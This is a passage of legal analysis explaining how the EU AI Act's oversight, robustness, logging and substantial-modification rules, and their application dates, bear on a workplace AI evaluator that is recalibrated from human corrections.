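The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and stop it. Read literally, the power to override concerns the case at hand. The article doesn't require an override to change later scores, so a company can keep overrides from affecting those scores and still comply.

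Article 26 of the Act, in the text the Council of the EU published when the Act was adopted in 2024, requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A team leader who has an override button but no time to use it would arguably lack that support. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before they start using such a system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Slow drift can take longer than that to show, so the support company might want to keep its record of corrections for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

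Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, developers of systems that continue to learn after they enter service must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also address any that remain. An evaluator that adds each correction to its instructions seems to be such a system. It is less clear whether one that changes only through approved releases "continues to learn" in the legal sense. The article also requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, for example by poisoning its training data. This may not cover a team leader who steers the evaluator through an ordinary login, since they are neither an outsider nor obviously unauthorised. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings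 in Article 15 more generally.

Recalibration can change who bears the main legal responsibility. A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system it bought legally becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's much heavier duties. The term covers changes that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. The instructions for use must describe any changes the provider has planned in advance. So if a supplier documents how customers may recalibrate its evaluator, and within what limits, a routine update is less likely to count as substantial.

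None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including those in employment and education, according to the amending law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

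The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification, which is hard to apply to evaluators that keep changing. An evaluator introduced in 2026 may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no record of which changes anyone foresaw. A year of small recalibrations might end its exemption, and without numbered versions the company would struggle to show what had changed.
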